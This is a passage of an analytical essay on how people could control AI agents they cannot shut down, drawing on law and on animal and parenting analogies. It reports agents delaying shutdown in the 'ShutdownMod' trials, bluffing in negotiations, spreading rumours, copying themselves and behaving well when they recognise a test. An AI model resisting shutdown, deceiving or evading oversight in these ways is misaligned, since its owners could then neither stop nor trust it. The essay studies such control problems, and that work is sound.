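In the law of command responsibility, a commander has effective control if he has the material ability to prevent or punish what his subordinates do. A title alone isn't enough. A commander with effective control may be guilty of a crime if he fails to take all the "necessary and reasonable measures" within his power.

Jean-Pierre Bemba led the MLC, a Congolese armed movement whose troops fought in the neighbouring Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. Trial judges at the International Criminal Court held him responsible for crimes the troops committed there. The appeal judges narrowed the case to one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging, and then considered whether he had done enough about them (ICC, 2018).

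Bemba had responded to reports of crimes with inquiries, a court martial, a speech, a visit to the country and letters to outside bodies. The trial judges found all of these too limited. The first inquiry, for instance, didn't pursue reports of rape and led to the trial of only seven soldiers, all for stealing minor items and small sums of money. The judges listed other steps Bemba could have taken, such as training and supervising the troops properly, giving clearer orders, investigating in earnest and changing where the troops were deployed.

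The appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two. According to the ICC's summary, the trial judges were wrong about his motives and what he could have done as a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country. Judges also can't fault a commander's measures merely because others carried them out badly, according to a passage of the judgment reproduced in *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018). If he sets up an independent inquiry, he must not interfere with it.

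The other two judges dissented and would have upheld the conviction (ICC, 2018). Amnesty International's *making sense of command responsibility* objected that the majority had not adequately addressed issues raised by its finding about remoteness. The acquittal depended on whether Bemba's measures were good enough, so the court did not rule that distance deprives a commander of effective control.

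The owner of the accountancy firm is something like a remote commander, and "material ability" is a good standard for her to apply to herself because it depends on what she could actually prevent, regardless of what her contract with the agent's provider entitles her to. Much of the trial judges' list also applies to her, because a commander can do most of it without being near enough to restrain a soldier. She can test the agent before giving it more accounts, read the ledgers, make her instructions clearer, and keep it away from clients who couldn't cope with a missed payday.

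Punishment works less well as a means of controlling AI agents than of controlling people. A court martial can influence soldiers who aren't on trial, because they understand that they could be next. Deleting one copy of an agent doesn't influence the other copies unless they learn of it and their training has made them respond to such news.

The ruling also suggests a difficulty for any law on agents that are out of reach. If a court can expect less of a principal whose agent is far away, she may be able to reduce her responsibility by sending it further. Bemba chose to send his troops abroad, and a principal usually decides where her agent will run. A court could avoid this problem by also judging that earlier decision, which similarly counts under the tracing condition.

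### Possession without touch

Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* (2016) describes a case that the legal scholar Ryan Calo has discussed. The steamship *Central America* had been on the Atlantic floor for about 130 years when a salvage company, the Columbus-America Discovery Group, found it. Other teams were looking for the wreck, and the company wanted a court to keep them away.

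Salvors normally took possession of a wreck by sending divers to it or by raising it. This wreck was nearly a mile and a half down, so the company sent a robot with cameras and moving parts. The court held that this was enough for possession. It called this "telepossession" and set out a test with four elements, which the bookkeeping agent's owner could also try to meet.

| Element of telepossession | The salvors | The owner of the bookkeeping agent |
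|---|---|---|
| Locating the thing | They had found the wreck | She may not know where every copy runs |
| Seeing it in real time | The robot sent live images | She can read the firm's ledgers, but not what unknown copies are doing |
| Having a device nearby that can manipulate it | The robot could move objects in the wreck | Banks can block payments, and a host can close a server, but neither can make the agent correct an invoice |
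| Intending to control it | They sought salvage rights | She does intend to |

Under the test, a court can recognise control without any human nearby, as long as people can see what is happening and act on it. Seeing and acting are also two of the steps in Chin and colleagues' control loop. But a wreck stays where it is and doesn't react. The salvors had to control their own robot and keep other salvors away, and the court helped keep competitors away by ordering them to stay out. The agent's owner needs the agent itself to respond, rather than protection from rivals, and a court order addressed to other people can't make the agent do so.

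### Software that has lost its owner

An agent might also keep running when nobody knows who owns it. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter that would keep gathering articles, sending them to subscribers, collecting payments and fulfilling its contracts even if every record of its owner disappeared.

Fagan thinks that two old rules of property law could give such software an owner. Under accession, something new belongs to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to, as the fruit on a tree belongs to whoever owns the land. Under first possession, an unowned thing belongs to the first person who takes control of it. Fagan recommends accession when people can trace the software to its creator. When they can't and the software runs on a large cloud provider's servers, he generally prefers first possession, which would make the owner the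 first party to gain decrypted access to the software and take custody of it. If nobody found this worthwhile, a government or charity could offer a bounty.

Of these rules, only first possession depends on control. If the bookkeeping agent started a hundred copies, accession could make the firm their owner even if the firm couldn't find any of them. First possession requires someone to get into the software and take charge of it. Someone who did this with one copy would own that copy but have no power over the other ninety-nine. If nobody could decrypt the software, it would have no owner under first possession.

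Fagan mainly wants someone to pay the software's taxes and answer for the damage it does. He considers letting an AI system own itself, but objects that it could hide its earnings by creating other systems that nobody could trace back to it. An owner is useful for these purposes even if she can't give the software orders.

Courts also have a way to act when a thing's owner is missing. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that a court can hear a case against the thing itself, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). The procedure let the court decide who was entitled to the casks, even against people who never appeared, without treating the casks as responsible for anything. It required the casks to be within the court's jurisdiction, where officials could seize them. Officials can seize a server in the same way, but the program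 on it may have copies in other countries.

### Control of a risk

When cars were new, American courts decided accident cases with the rules developed for horses and buggies. Soh (2021), in *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles*, quotes a 1919 legal treatise that placed liability on whoever had "control" of a car's movements. Some Australian traffic laws define driving as being in control of a vehicle. Soh concludes that drivers are liable because they control cars, so the law can still apply to a driverless car if someone else controls it.

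Finding that person is harder because driving consists of several tasks. A widely used engineering standard separates choosing the destination from steering and braking, and from manoeuvres such as changing lanes. A passenger in an automated car might only choose the destination.

Soh argues that courts and engineers mean different things by control. If a defect made a car's front wheels turn at random however the driver steered, an engineer would say that the driver had no control over the car's direction. In tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful harm, a person has control if they are in a position to determine the risk of harm. Soh holds that active physical control is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for control in this legal sense.

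In one Australian case, the company Apand ran a potato-growing experiment and supplied diseased seed to a farm. Regulations then barred neighbouring farms from selling their potatoes in Western Australia. The court held that Apand owed a duty of care to a family who lost money this way, even though it hadn't planted the seed or made the regulations. The court emphasised that Apand had controlled the experiment and where it took place.

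In an English case, a court held a council liable for abuse committed by foster parents. The foster parents ran their own household, mostly without immediate supervision. But the court found that the council had a significant degree of control through its powers to approve, inspect and supervise what they did, and to remove the children.

The council and Apand had different kinds of control. The council could act during a placement, whereas Apand made its decision at the start and then had no say over what the regulators did. Apand is closer to Dennett's rifleman, who can't redirect the bullet after firing. This difference may not matter when deciding who should pay, since both the company and the council could reduce the risk, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether she can still change what an agent does.

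The owner of the accountancy firm has some control of each kind. When she gave the agent access to her clients' accounts, she chose a risk, as Apand did. She can also ask the banks to withdraw that access. This is rather like removing the children from the foster home, because it protects the clients without changing how the agent behaves. She might therefore keep control in Soh's sense even if she could no longer give the agent any orders.

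Soh finds that manufacturers, software developers, fleet operators and consumers each control some of an automated car's risks. Australia's National Transport Commission proposed a simpler rule that treats the company that certifies an automated driving system as being in control whenever the system is switched on. Accident victims would then know whom to pursue. But the rule would apply even if nobody at the company was watching the car or could have braked it.

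### Answering for an agent without being able to steer it

Judges usually have to decide who controlled something because somebody wants compensation or a conviction. A finding of control may therefore reflect who ought to pay or who can afford to. Soh cites a suggestion by the English judge Lord Denning that, after Parliament made insurance compulsory, courts became readier to hold drivers negligent even when they weren't at fault. Insurance had not given drivers more control over their cars.

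Liability and the ability to steer can come apart in both directions.

| | Can direct what happens | Cannot direct what happens |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers for it** | A driver with working brakes | A firm that must pay for an order its agent placed after the firm had dismissed it |
| **Doesn't answer for it** | Someone who secretly directs an AI system and has hidden every link to it | A passer-by |

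Fagan discusses hidden owners of this kind, who might avoid an AI system's taxes and liabilities by making it look independent while it works for them. Desai and Riedl describe the opposite case, in which a company was held liable for what its chatbot said. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could have a discount. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed. Air Canada hadn't wanted the chatbot to give that answer, though it could presumably have corrected or withdrawn the chatbot.

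These legal ideas also assume that somebody will respond to the law. A lawyer or a soldier can understand a penalty and want to avoid it, a supplier can read a warning and refuse an order, and a bailiff can seize a cask of wine. Alexander and colleagues observe that the legal division between persons and objects works best when objects are predictable and under the control of persons. An AI agent that nobody can physically stop may not respond to threats and may be impossible to seize, so the law has to work through the people and companies around it.

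### Whether it is enough that someone answers

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay think the law can manage AI agents mainly with existing rules. In their view, the law can attribute an AI system's actions to a human or corporate principal, so it doesn't have to treat the system as a person or decide whether the system has a mind.

A man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. A Virginia court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it, whatever he privately intended. US statutes also recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review at the time. A principal who gives an AI system a broad mandate takes on the risk of how the system uses it, so her risk grows with the system's autonomy.

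Gervais and Nay support this with two experiments on how far AI agents depart from their instructions. In the first, an agent had to build a web server while the researchers introduced faults such as missing software and damaged settings. Over 50 trials, it tried new approaches and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated software licences 100 times. They always reached agreement, and they bluffed without being told to, for example by inventing budget limits. Under ordinary agency rules, a principal is generally liable for misrepresentations her agent makes within its authority, so she could be liable for one she didn't know about.

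The experiments provide modest evidence. Gervais and Nay report that Claude Code, an AI programming agent, designed and ran them and did the preliminary evaluation, with little human direction. But the legal argument depends only on the fairly uncontroversial point that agents do things their principals didn't specify.

Their reply is convincing on liability. If the bookkeeping agent pays the wrong supplier, the client should be able to recover the money from the firm without proving that the owner could have stopped the payment. Attribution can also encourage people to keep control of their agents. Suppose the firm can pay its bank £2,000 a year to require a second approval for large payments, and that this cuts the yearly chance of a £100,000 loss from 5 percent to 1 percent. The check prevents an average of £4,000 in losses a year. The firm will probably buy it if it has to pay for such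 losses, but otherwise has little financial reason to.

The incentive weakens if the firm can't pay. If everything it owns is worth £30,000, that is the most it can lose, and the check saves it only £1,200 a year. It would be better off financially skipping the check and risking bankruptcy. Soh describes a similar problem in the early history of motoring in Britain, when accident victims won expensive lawsuits against drivers who had no money. Parliament made motor insurance compulsory in 1930. Compulsory insurance for AI agents could help in the same way, and an insurer that had to cover the whole £100,000 would have good reason to insist on the second approval.

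Attribution also requires finding a principal, and Fagan's hidden owners would be hard to find. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that attribution is even harder in criminal law. If a trading system manipulated the market in a way nobody had intended, it might be hard to identify a guilty person. They suggest asking whether someone was reckless in deploying the system. They reject blaming the system itself because it can't be "punished, deterred, or shamed". For the same reason, a judgment against its principal may not change what the system does next.

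Gervais and Nay aim to preserve human responsibility and don't claim that it amounts to control. Liability mostly influences what people do before an agent starts work. Once the agent is out of reach, its principal may be willing to pay any amount to stop it but have no way to do so. A client who loses £5,000 to a wrong payment may be satisfied when the firm pays it back. But if money can't repair the harm, the people who suffer it would have been better off with someone who could stop the agent.

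## Comparisons with the control of animals

A court can make someone pay for what an AI agent does, but that doesn't stop the agent. Riders can stop horses that weigh about half a tonne, even though no rider could hold one that was determined to run. Horses and other working animals are the oldest examples of people directing something stronger than themselves, so they may help show how the owner of the accountancy firm could direct an agent she can't shut down.

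### What a rider controls

Being able to control more of a horse's movements helps a rider only if she knows which movements to command. If she had to command every muscle, which might seem like complete control, the horse would soon fall. She can't tell exactly how hard each hoof is pressing on the ground, and even if she could, she couldn't work out in time which muscles to tighten.

Riders usually want to change one thing and have the horse adjust the rest. When a rider turns the horse left, it finds new places to put its feet, and when she asks it to gallop, its heart and lungs speed up on their own. She has to supply the route because the horse does not know where the next village is, but she can leave most of the walking to the horse and still correct its path when another rider comes the other way.

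A rider's order to gallop works only if the horse treats the right result as the point of the order. Galloping uses up oxygen and carries the horse forward. The horse breathes harder to restore the oxygen, but it doesn't turn back to undo the distance. Horses get this right because riders nearly always want the same thing when they ask for speed.

A bookkeeping agent gets orders with less obvious purposes. Suppose its owner wants more cash in the bank and tells the agent to pay suppliers later, without saying why. If the agent uses the extra cash to pay off a loan early, it has followed her order but defeated the purpose. She can correct this if she notices, but the agent would fill in the details better if it knew why she gave the order.

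A rider and a horse also don't divide a fixed amount of control between them. If the horse learns to jump ditches and does so when the rider asks, she can direct more of what it does. If it jumps only when it wants to, she gains no control and may fall off. Similarly, when an agent learns to rent its own servers, its owner gains control if she can direct the renting. If she can't, she controls a smaller share of what the agent does.

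### Loose and tight reins

In the NASA report *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (2003), Flemisch, Adams and colleagues propose the horse as a model for automated cars and aircraft. They imagine a cyclist in a crowded park, who has to stop to read his map, and a policeman on horseback, who can read his while riding because the horse avoids the trees and the people.

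A rider can let the horse choose its path on a loose rein or direct its movements more closely on a tight rein, as in dressage. Flemisch and colleagues suggest that these may be the two ends of a continuum. Even on a loose rein, the rider feels what the horse is doing and can tighten the rein at any moment. The researchers contrast this with the automated aircraft of the late twentieth century, whose pilots set the controls, watched the displays and were often quoted as asking, "What is it doing now?"

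A rider uses a rein both to feel what the horse is doing and to direct it. For the owner of the bookkeeping agent, a loose rein might be a running display of payments that she can glance at while doing other work, with a way to hold all further payments until she approves them. Reading the accounts at the end of the day wouldn't count as a loose rein, because she would learn of a mistake hours after it happened. Even the display might be too slow. A horse walking at 1.5 metres a second covers three metres while its rider looks away for two seconds, but an agent that makes ten payments a second would make twenty before its owner looked back.

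The rein also works only if the horse pays attention to it. Flemisch and colleagues warn that riding takes substantial training and that riders must stay vigilant even on routine rides. A horse that is handled inconsistently becomes tense and may start to ignore its rider. Horses live in social hierarchies, and one that senses its rider is uncertain may stop following her lead, particularly in danger. Flemisch and colleagues propose vehicles that would enter a safe state, such as stopping, when they receive no direction, much as a permission lapses when nobody renews it. They don't propose vehicles that routinely run without a human operator, but people often want AI agents to work that way.

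Jarrahi and Ahalt (2024), in *What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach us About Effective Human-AI Interactions*, extend the comparison to AI in general. They separate taming, which reduces the harm a powerful animal or system might do, from habituation, which prepares it to work in human surroundings. Riders come to trust horses they can predict, and Jarrahi and Ahalt find general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT too inconsistent for this kind of trust. They suggest narrower models for specialised work. They want humans to keep final authority and responsibility, and they treat the rein as a symbol of both.

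This is sensible advice for working with AI that accepts human authority, but it doesn't explain how to get AI to accept it. One of their main examples is software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans, and a radiologist can ignore its marks. They also recommend letting AI systems learn by trial and error, as horses do. A horse that misjudges a practice fence knocks down a pole, but an agent that makes a payroll mistake may leave hundreds of people without wages, so its owner would want it to make most of its mistakes on dummy accounts.

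### Dogs that chase and dogs that refuse

In the Gresham College lecture *Taming AI*, Jones (2026) argues that training is not enough and that AI also needs guardrails, meaning constraints on what it can do. His example is a well-trained dog, which may follow commands reliably and still run after a squirrel. He compares guardrails to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which physically limit the reaction, and cites Chernobyl as an example of how badly designed constraints can fail catastrophically.

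A dog's training may fail only when a squirrel appears, so its owner could practise in an empty garden for years without discovering the problem. Thornley has a similar worry about agents with the wrong goals, because training may never include a situation in which they would act on those goals. A lead would physically stop the dog, but the owner of an agent she can't physically stop has to rely on someone else to restrain it, such as a bank that caps what the agent can pay.

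Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse an order to step forward when a car is coming, a skill they call intelligent disobedience. The refusal serves the handler's aim of crossing the street safely. It also carries out an earlier decision, since the handler accepted a dog that would refuse such orders. Pettit's friend with the passport similarly refuses a request on terms that the passport's owner set. If control required every order to take effect, the handler would have less control over a dog trained this way than over one that obeyed and walked into the road.

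A guide dog's refusals can be useful even if most of them are mistaken. Suppose a handler gives 1,000 orders to go forward, ten of which would lead into traffic. The dog refuses nine of those ten and 20 of the 990 safe orders. Although 20 of its 29 refusals are mistaken, each mistake delays the handler by only a few seconds, while each correct refusal may prevent a serious accident.

The balance changes if the order is to stop. If an agent received 1,000 orders to stop, ten of them harmful, and made the same proportion of mistakes, it would carry on 20 times when it should have stopped. A guide dog that wrongly refuses to move leaves its handler safe on the kerb, but an agent that wrongly refuses to stop may go on emptying an account. This is a good reason to let an agent refuse some orders to act but require it to obey orders to stop.

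The rule needs an exception for stops that would be dangerous. A guide dog halfway across a road should carry on to the other side even if its handler tells it to halt. An agent told to stop in the middle of a transfer might likewise need to finish or reverse it. But some agents in the *ShutdownMod* trials also wrote "I was nearly finished" when they postponed a shutdown. The owner could guard against such delays by deciding beforehand which operations the agent may complete and how long it may take.

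An agent that refuses should also make its refusal obvious. Flemisch and colleagues want an automated vehicle to follow its user's wishes unless it has good reason not to. In that case, they want it to make clear how serious the situation is and what it proposes to do. A guide dog's handler can feel at once that the dog has stopped. If an AI agent silently withholds a payment, its owner may learn about it only when the supplier complains, and until then she can't tell a justified refusal from a fault.

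### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Dogs and their wild relatives also appear in a framework for classifying AI agents. Jordi Weinstock, a law lecturer who developed it with colleagues, describes it in Harvard's 2026 interview *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*. The framework rates an agent on its domesticity and its dangerousness. Domesticity covers the agent's relationship to a responsible party, or how far anyone can control it. An agent rates as more dangerous if, for instance, it has access to money.

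| Animal | Domesticated? | Dangerousness | Weinstock's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Yes | Low | Air Canada's chatbot, which wrongly offered a discount |
| Pit bull | Yes | High | A military AI system with a clear owner |
| Fox | No | Low | An agent that spread false rumours about a person who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | No | High | An agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet and has no clear owner |

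Weinstock adds a comparison with strays, meaning agents that someone started and then forgot. He also thinks agents could come to report to one another through thousands of layers, until nobody could trace their actions to a human. One of his remedies is to identify an agent's owner, as a dog collar does. A bank's website could turn away any agent without this identification, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy.

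The law behind the framework is much older. Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, imagines a farmer's pet, Fang, that escapes and kills a neighbour's chickens. If Fang is a wolf, the farmer has to pay even if Fang had always been tame, because common law makes owners of dangerous wild animals liable even when they are not at fault. If Fang is a Chihuahua, the neighbour generally has to show that the farmer knew this particular dog was dangerous, a requirement lawyers sometimes call the "one free bite" rule.

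In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) doubts that courts could sort AI systems into wild and tame. Humans program and train every system for some task, so all of them are in a sense domesticated, but nobody can follow their reasoning well enough to say which are predictable. She also points out that an owner who knows of the danger is strictly liable in either case. She prefers to treat the system as an agent whose human principal pays for the damage.

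The rule about known danger might suit AI agents better than it suits dogs. One Pomeranian's bite is little evidence about other Pomeranians, but if one copy of a bookkeeping agent pays a forged invoice, everyone who uses the same model has reason to expect the same mistake. A court could therefore treat one copy's mistake as a warning about all of them, at least until an update changed how the model behaved.

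Still, these rules mainly settle who pays for harm. A wolf's owner is liable even if she could not have restrained it, and the law is strict partly because wolves are so hard to control. Weinstock's scale of domesticity can obscure the difference between liability and control, because an agent can have a legally responsible owner and still ignore all her instructions. A court deciding who should compensate the bookkeeping agent's clients would treat it like a pit bull, even though it might be as hard for its owner to stop as a wolf. The collar does add some control, since a bank that checks collars can refuse an agent whose owner has disowned it.

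### Whether machines are too different from animals

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, object to comparing robots with animals at all. They argue that the comparison misleads people about robots' moral status, about legal liability, and about how the treatment of robots affects the treatment of other people. According to ViSmedia's *Robots Should not be Treated Like Animals*, they accept that people can train and become attached to both, and that both can help or harm, but they distinguish animals, as living things that suffer, from machines.

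Johnson and Verdicchio agree that makers and owners should be liable for robots, but they would base that liability on the law on manufactured products. They think humans know and control robots far more fully than animals, because humans design a robot's circuits, write its software and guide its learning, while an animal's owner trains a creature that humans did not design.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are robots like animals?* (2019) replies that people have also shaped domestic animals through many generations of breeding, and that large teams build robots from parts and software that nobody on the team fully understands. Knowing how something works also doesn't necessarily make someone responsible for it. Biologists have mapped the neural circuitry of the worm *C. elegans*, but they aren't responsible for what it does. The reply is especially convincing for agents based on language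 models, because developers can't say in detail what the models have learned.

Suffering may be a real difference between animals and AI agents, but it has less to do with whether an agent would obey than with how much control people may ethically take. Riders train horses by applying pressure and releasing it when the horse responds, and the horse presumably moves partly to end the discomfort. Developers can train a model to respond to an order whether or not the model feels anything. As for the ethics of control, Philosophical Disquisitions describes how the neuroscientist José Delgado stopped a charging bull with a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. Farmers could presumably control their bulls this way, and the main reason they don't is probably that it would be cruel.

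### A mother and her infant

Horses and dogs are less intelligent than the people who control them. At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said that the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Hinton expects capable AI agents to try to stay alive and gain more control. He therefore wants developers to give them something like maternal instincts instead of trying to dominate them.

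An infant has some control over its mother. If it is hungry, it cries, and if she picks it up without feeding it, it goes on crying until she tries something else. This corrects her mistakes and reliably gets the infant fed. But its control extends only to things she already wants for it. She will hold it still for a vaccination even if it screams throughout. The infant gets care without choosing what the care consists of, so it falls well short of directing her across a range of orders and circumstances.

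Hinton has also said that people need AI mothers rather than AI assistants because, as TechCentral.ie quotes him, an assistant can be fired but "you can't fire your mother". An AI that can't be fired would worry someone who wanted to correct or replace it. A relative, a doctor or a court can step in when a human mother neglects her child, but if a superintelligent AI neglected people, only another AI might be strong enough to intervene.

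A superintelligent AI might be able to remove its maternal instincts. Hinton, as Rogelberg reports, answers that most AI mothers wouldn't want to, because they wouldn't want people to die. This is plausible if the developers have got the instincts right, but otherwise the AI might protect the flawed instincts too. Sparrow raises this worry about making an AI's motives permanent.

Children also grow up, and most mothers gradually let them run their own lives, but in Hinton's comparison people would remain infants indefinitely. If nobody could control a superintelligence, a caring one might still be the best outcome available, and Hinton may well be right to prefer it to an indifferent one. But people would live under what Pettit calls domination, as pets with kind owners do in Sparrow's comparison.

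### What carries over to AI agents

People feed horses and dogs and have bred them to live with humans. Developers can shape an AI model more directly than a breeder can shape a dog, but they have much less time to learn how it behaves. People learn a breed's temperament by living with it over many generations, while a new model may be in use for only a few months before the next one replaces it. The comparison with animals therefore supports the claim that people can make something stronger than themselves disposed to obey, but it doesn't support confidence that they would quickly know whether they had succeeded.

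Feeding an animal gives people power over it, but they have less of this power over an agent with its own money. Weinstock repeats the story that wolves domesticated themselves by sitting at the edge of the village and behaving well enough for people to feed them. He hopes ownerless agents will accept human rules in a similar way. This could work on agents that need something people can withhold. The bookkeeping agent needs access to clients' accounts to do its job, but it no longer needs the firm's money to keep running.

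If a horse becomes dangerous, its owner can shut it in a stable or have a vet kill it. A rider can do neither while she is on its back, so she relies on its training. Horses therefore show that obedience can last for hours when nobody can use force. Their good record over the years is weaker evidence, because people remove the dangerous ones. If one safe horse in 50 turned dangerous each year and nobody removed any, about 18 in 100 would be dangerous after ten years. Scherer notes that even the digital equivalent of a death penalty would be hard to impose on a system spread over several jurisdictions.

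A horse may learn that it can throw a particular rider, but it doesn't understand the whole arrangement of stables, owners and vets and can't plan around it. An agent based on a language model can describe how its owner controls it, and perhaps notice when one of her controls isn't working. This understanding can also make an agent easier to control. Weinstock points out that AI systems learn from what people write, so laws that give agents a clear role might influence how they behave. An agent can also follow rules that a horse couldn't, such as one about who may approve large payments. A rider's method of changing one thing and leaving the rest to the horse may therefore work even better with an agent. Her way of testing the horse doesn't carry over so well, because an agent might behave well because it has recognised a test, which isn't why a horse stays calm near traffic in training.

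Animals can't copy themselves, but an AI agent might. If someone shuts down nine of an agent's ten copies and the number of copies then doubles every day, there will be 16 after four days. Trying to catch every runaway is therefore a poor plan for agents, and an ID, like the one on a dog's collar, is less useful if every copy has the same one. A bank can still refuse every copy if it checks each request. Flemisch and colleagues warn that vehicles modelled on a herd could produce a stampede. Copies of one agent may be even more likely to go wrong together.

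Finally, animals are less intelligent than their keepers, though a controller doesn't have to be better at everything. A horse is better than its rider at keeping its balance on rough ground, and Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues proposed the horse as a design metaphor for aircraft whose automation outperforms human operators in a range of situations. But the rider knows the way to the village and how to work the latch on the stable door. An agent that was better than its owner at planning as well as bookkeeping would remove that advantage, and nothing about horses or dogs suggests that the owner could still direct it. An infant is less intelligent than its mother, but it mostly receives care from her rather than directing her.

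An agent that is better than its owner only at bookkeeping is still much like a horse in how it can be controlled. The owner may be unable to check its tax calculations line by line, but she can decide which clients it works for and ask their employees whether they were paid.
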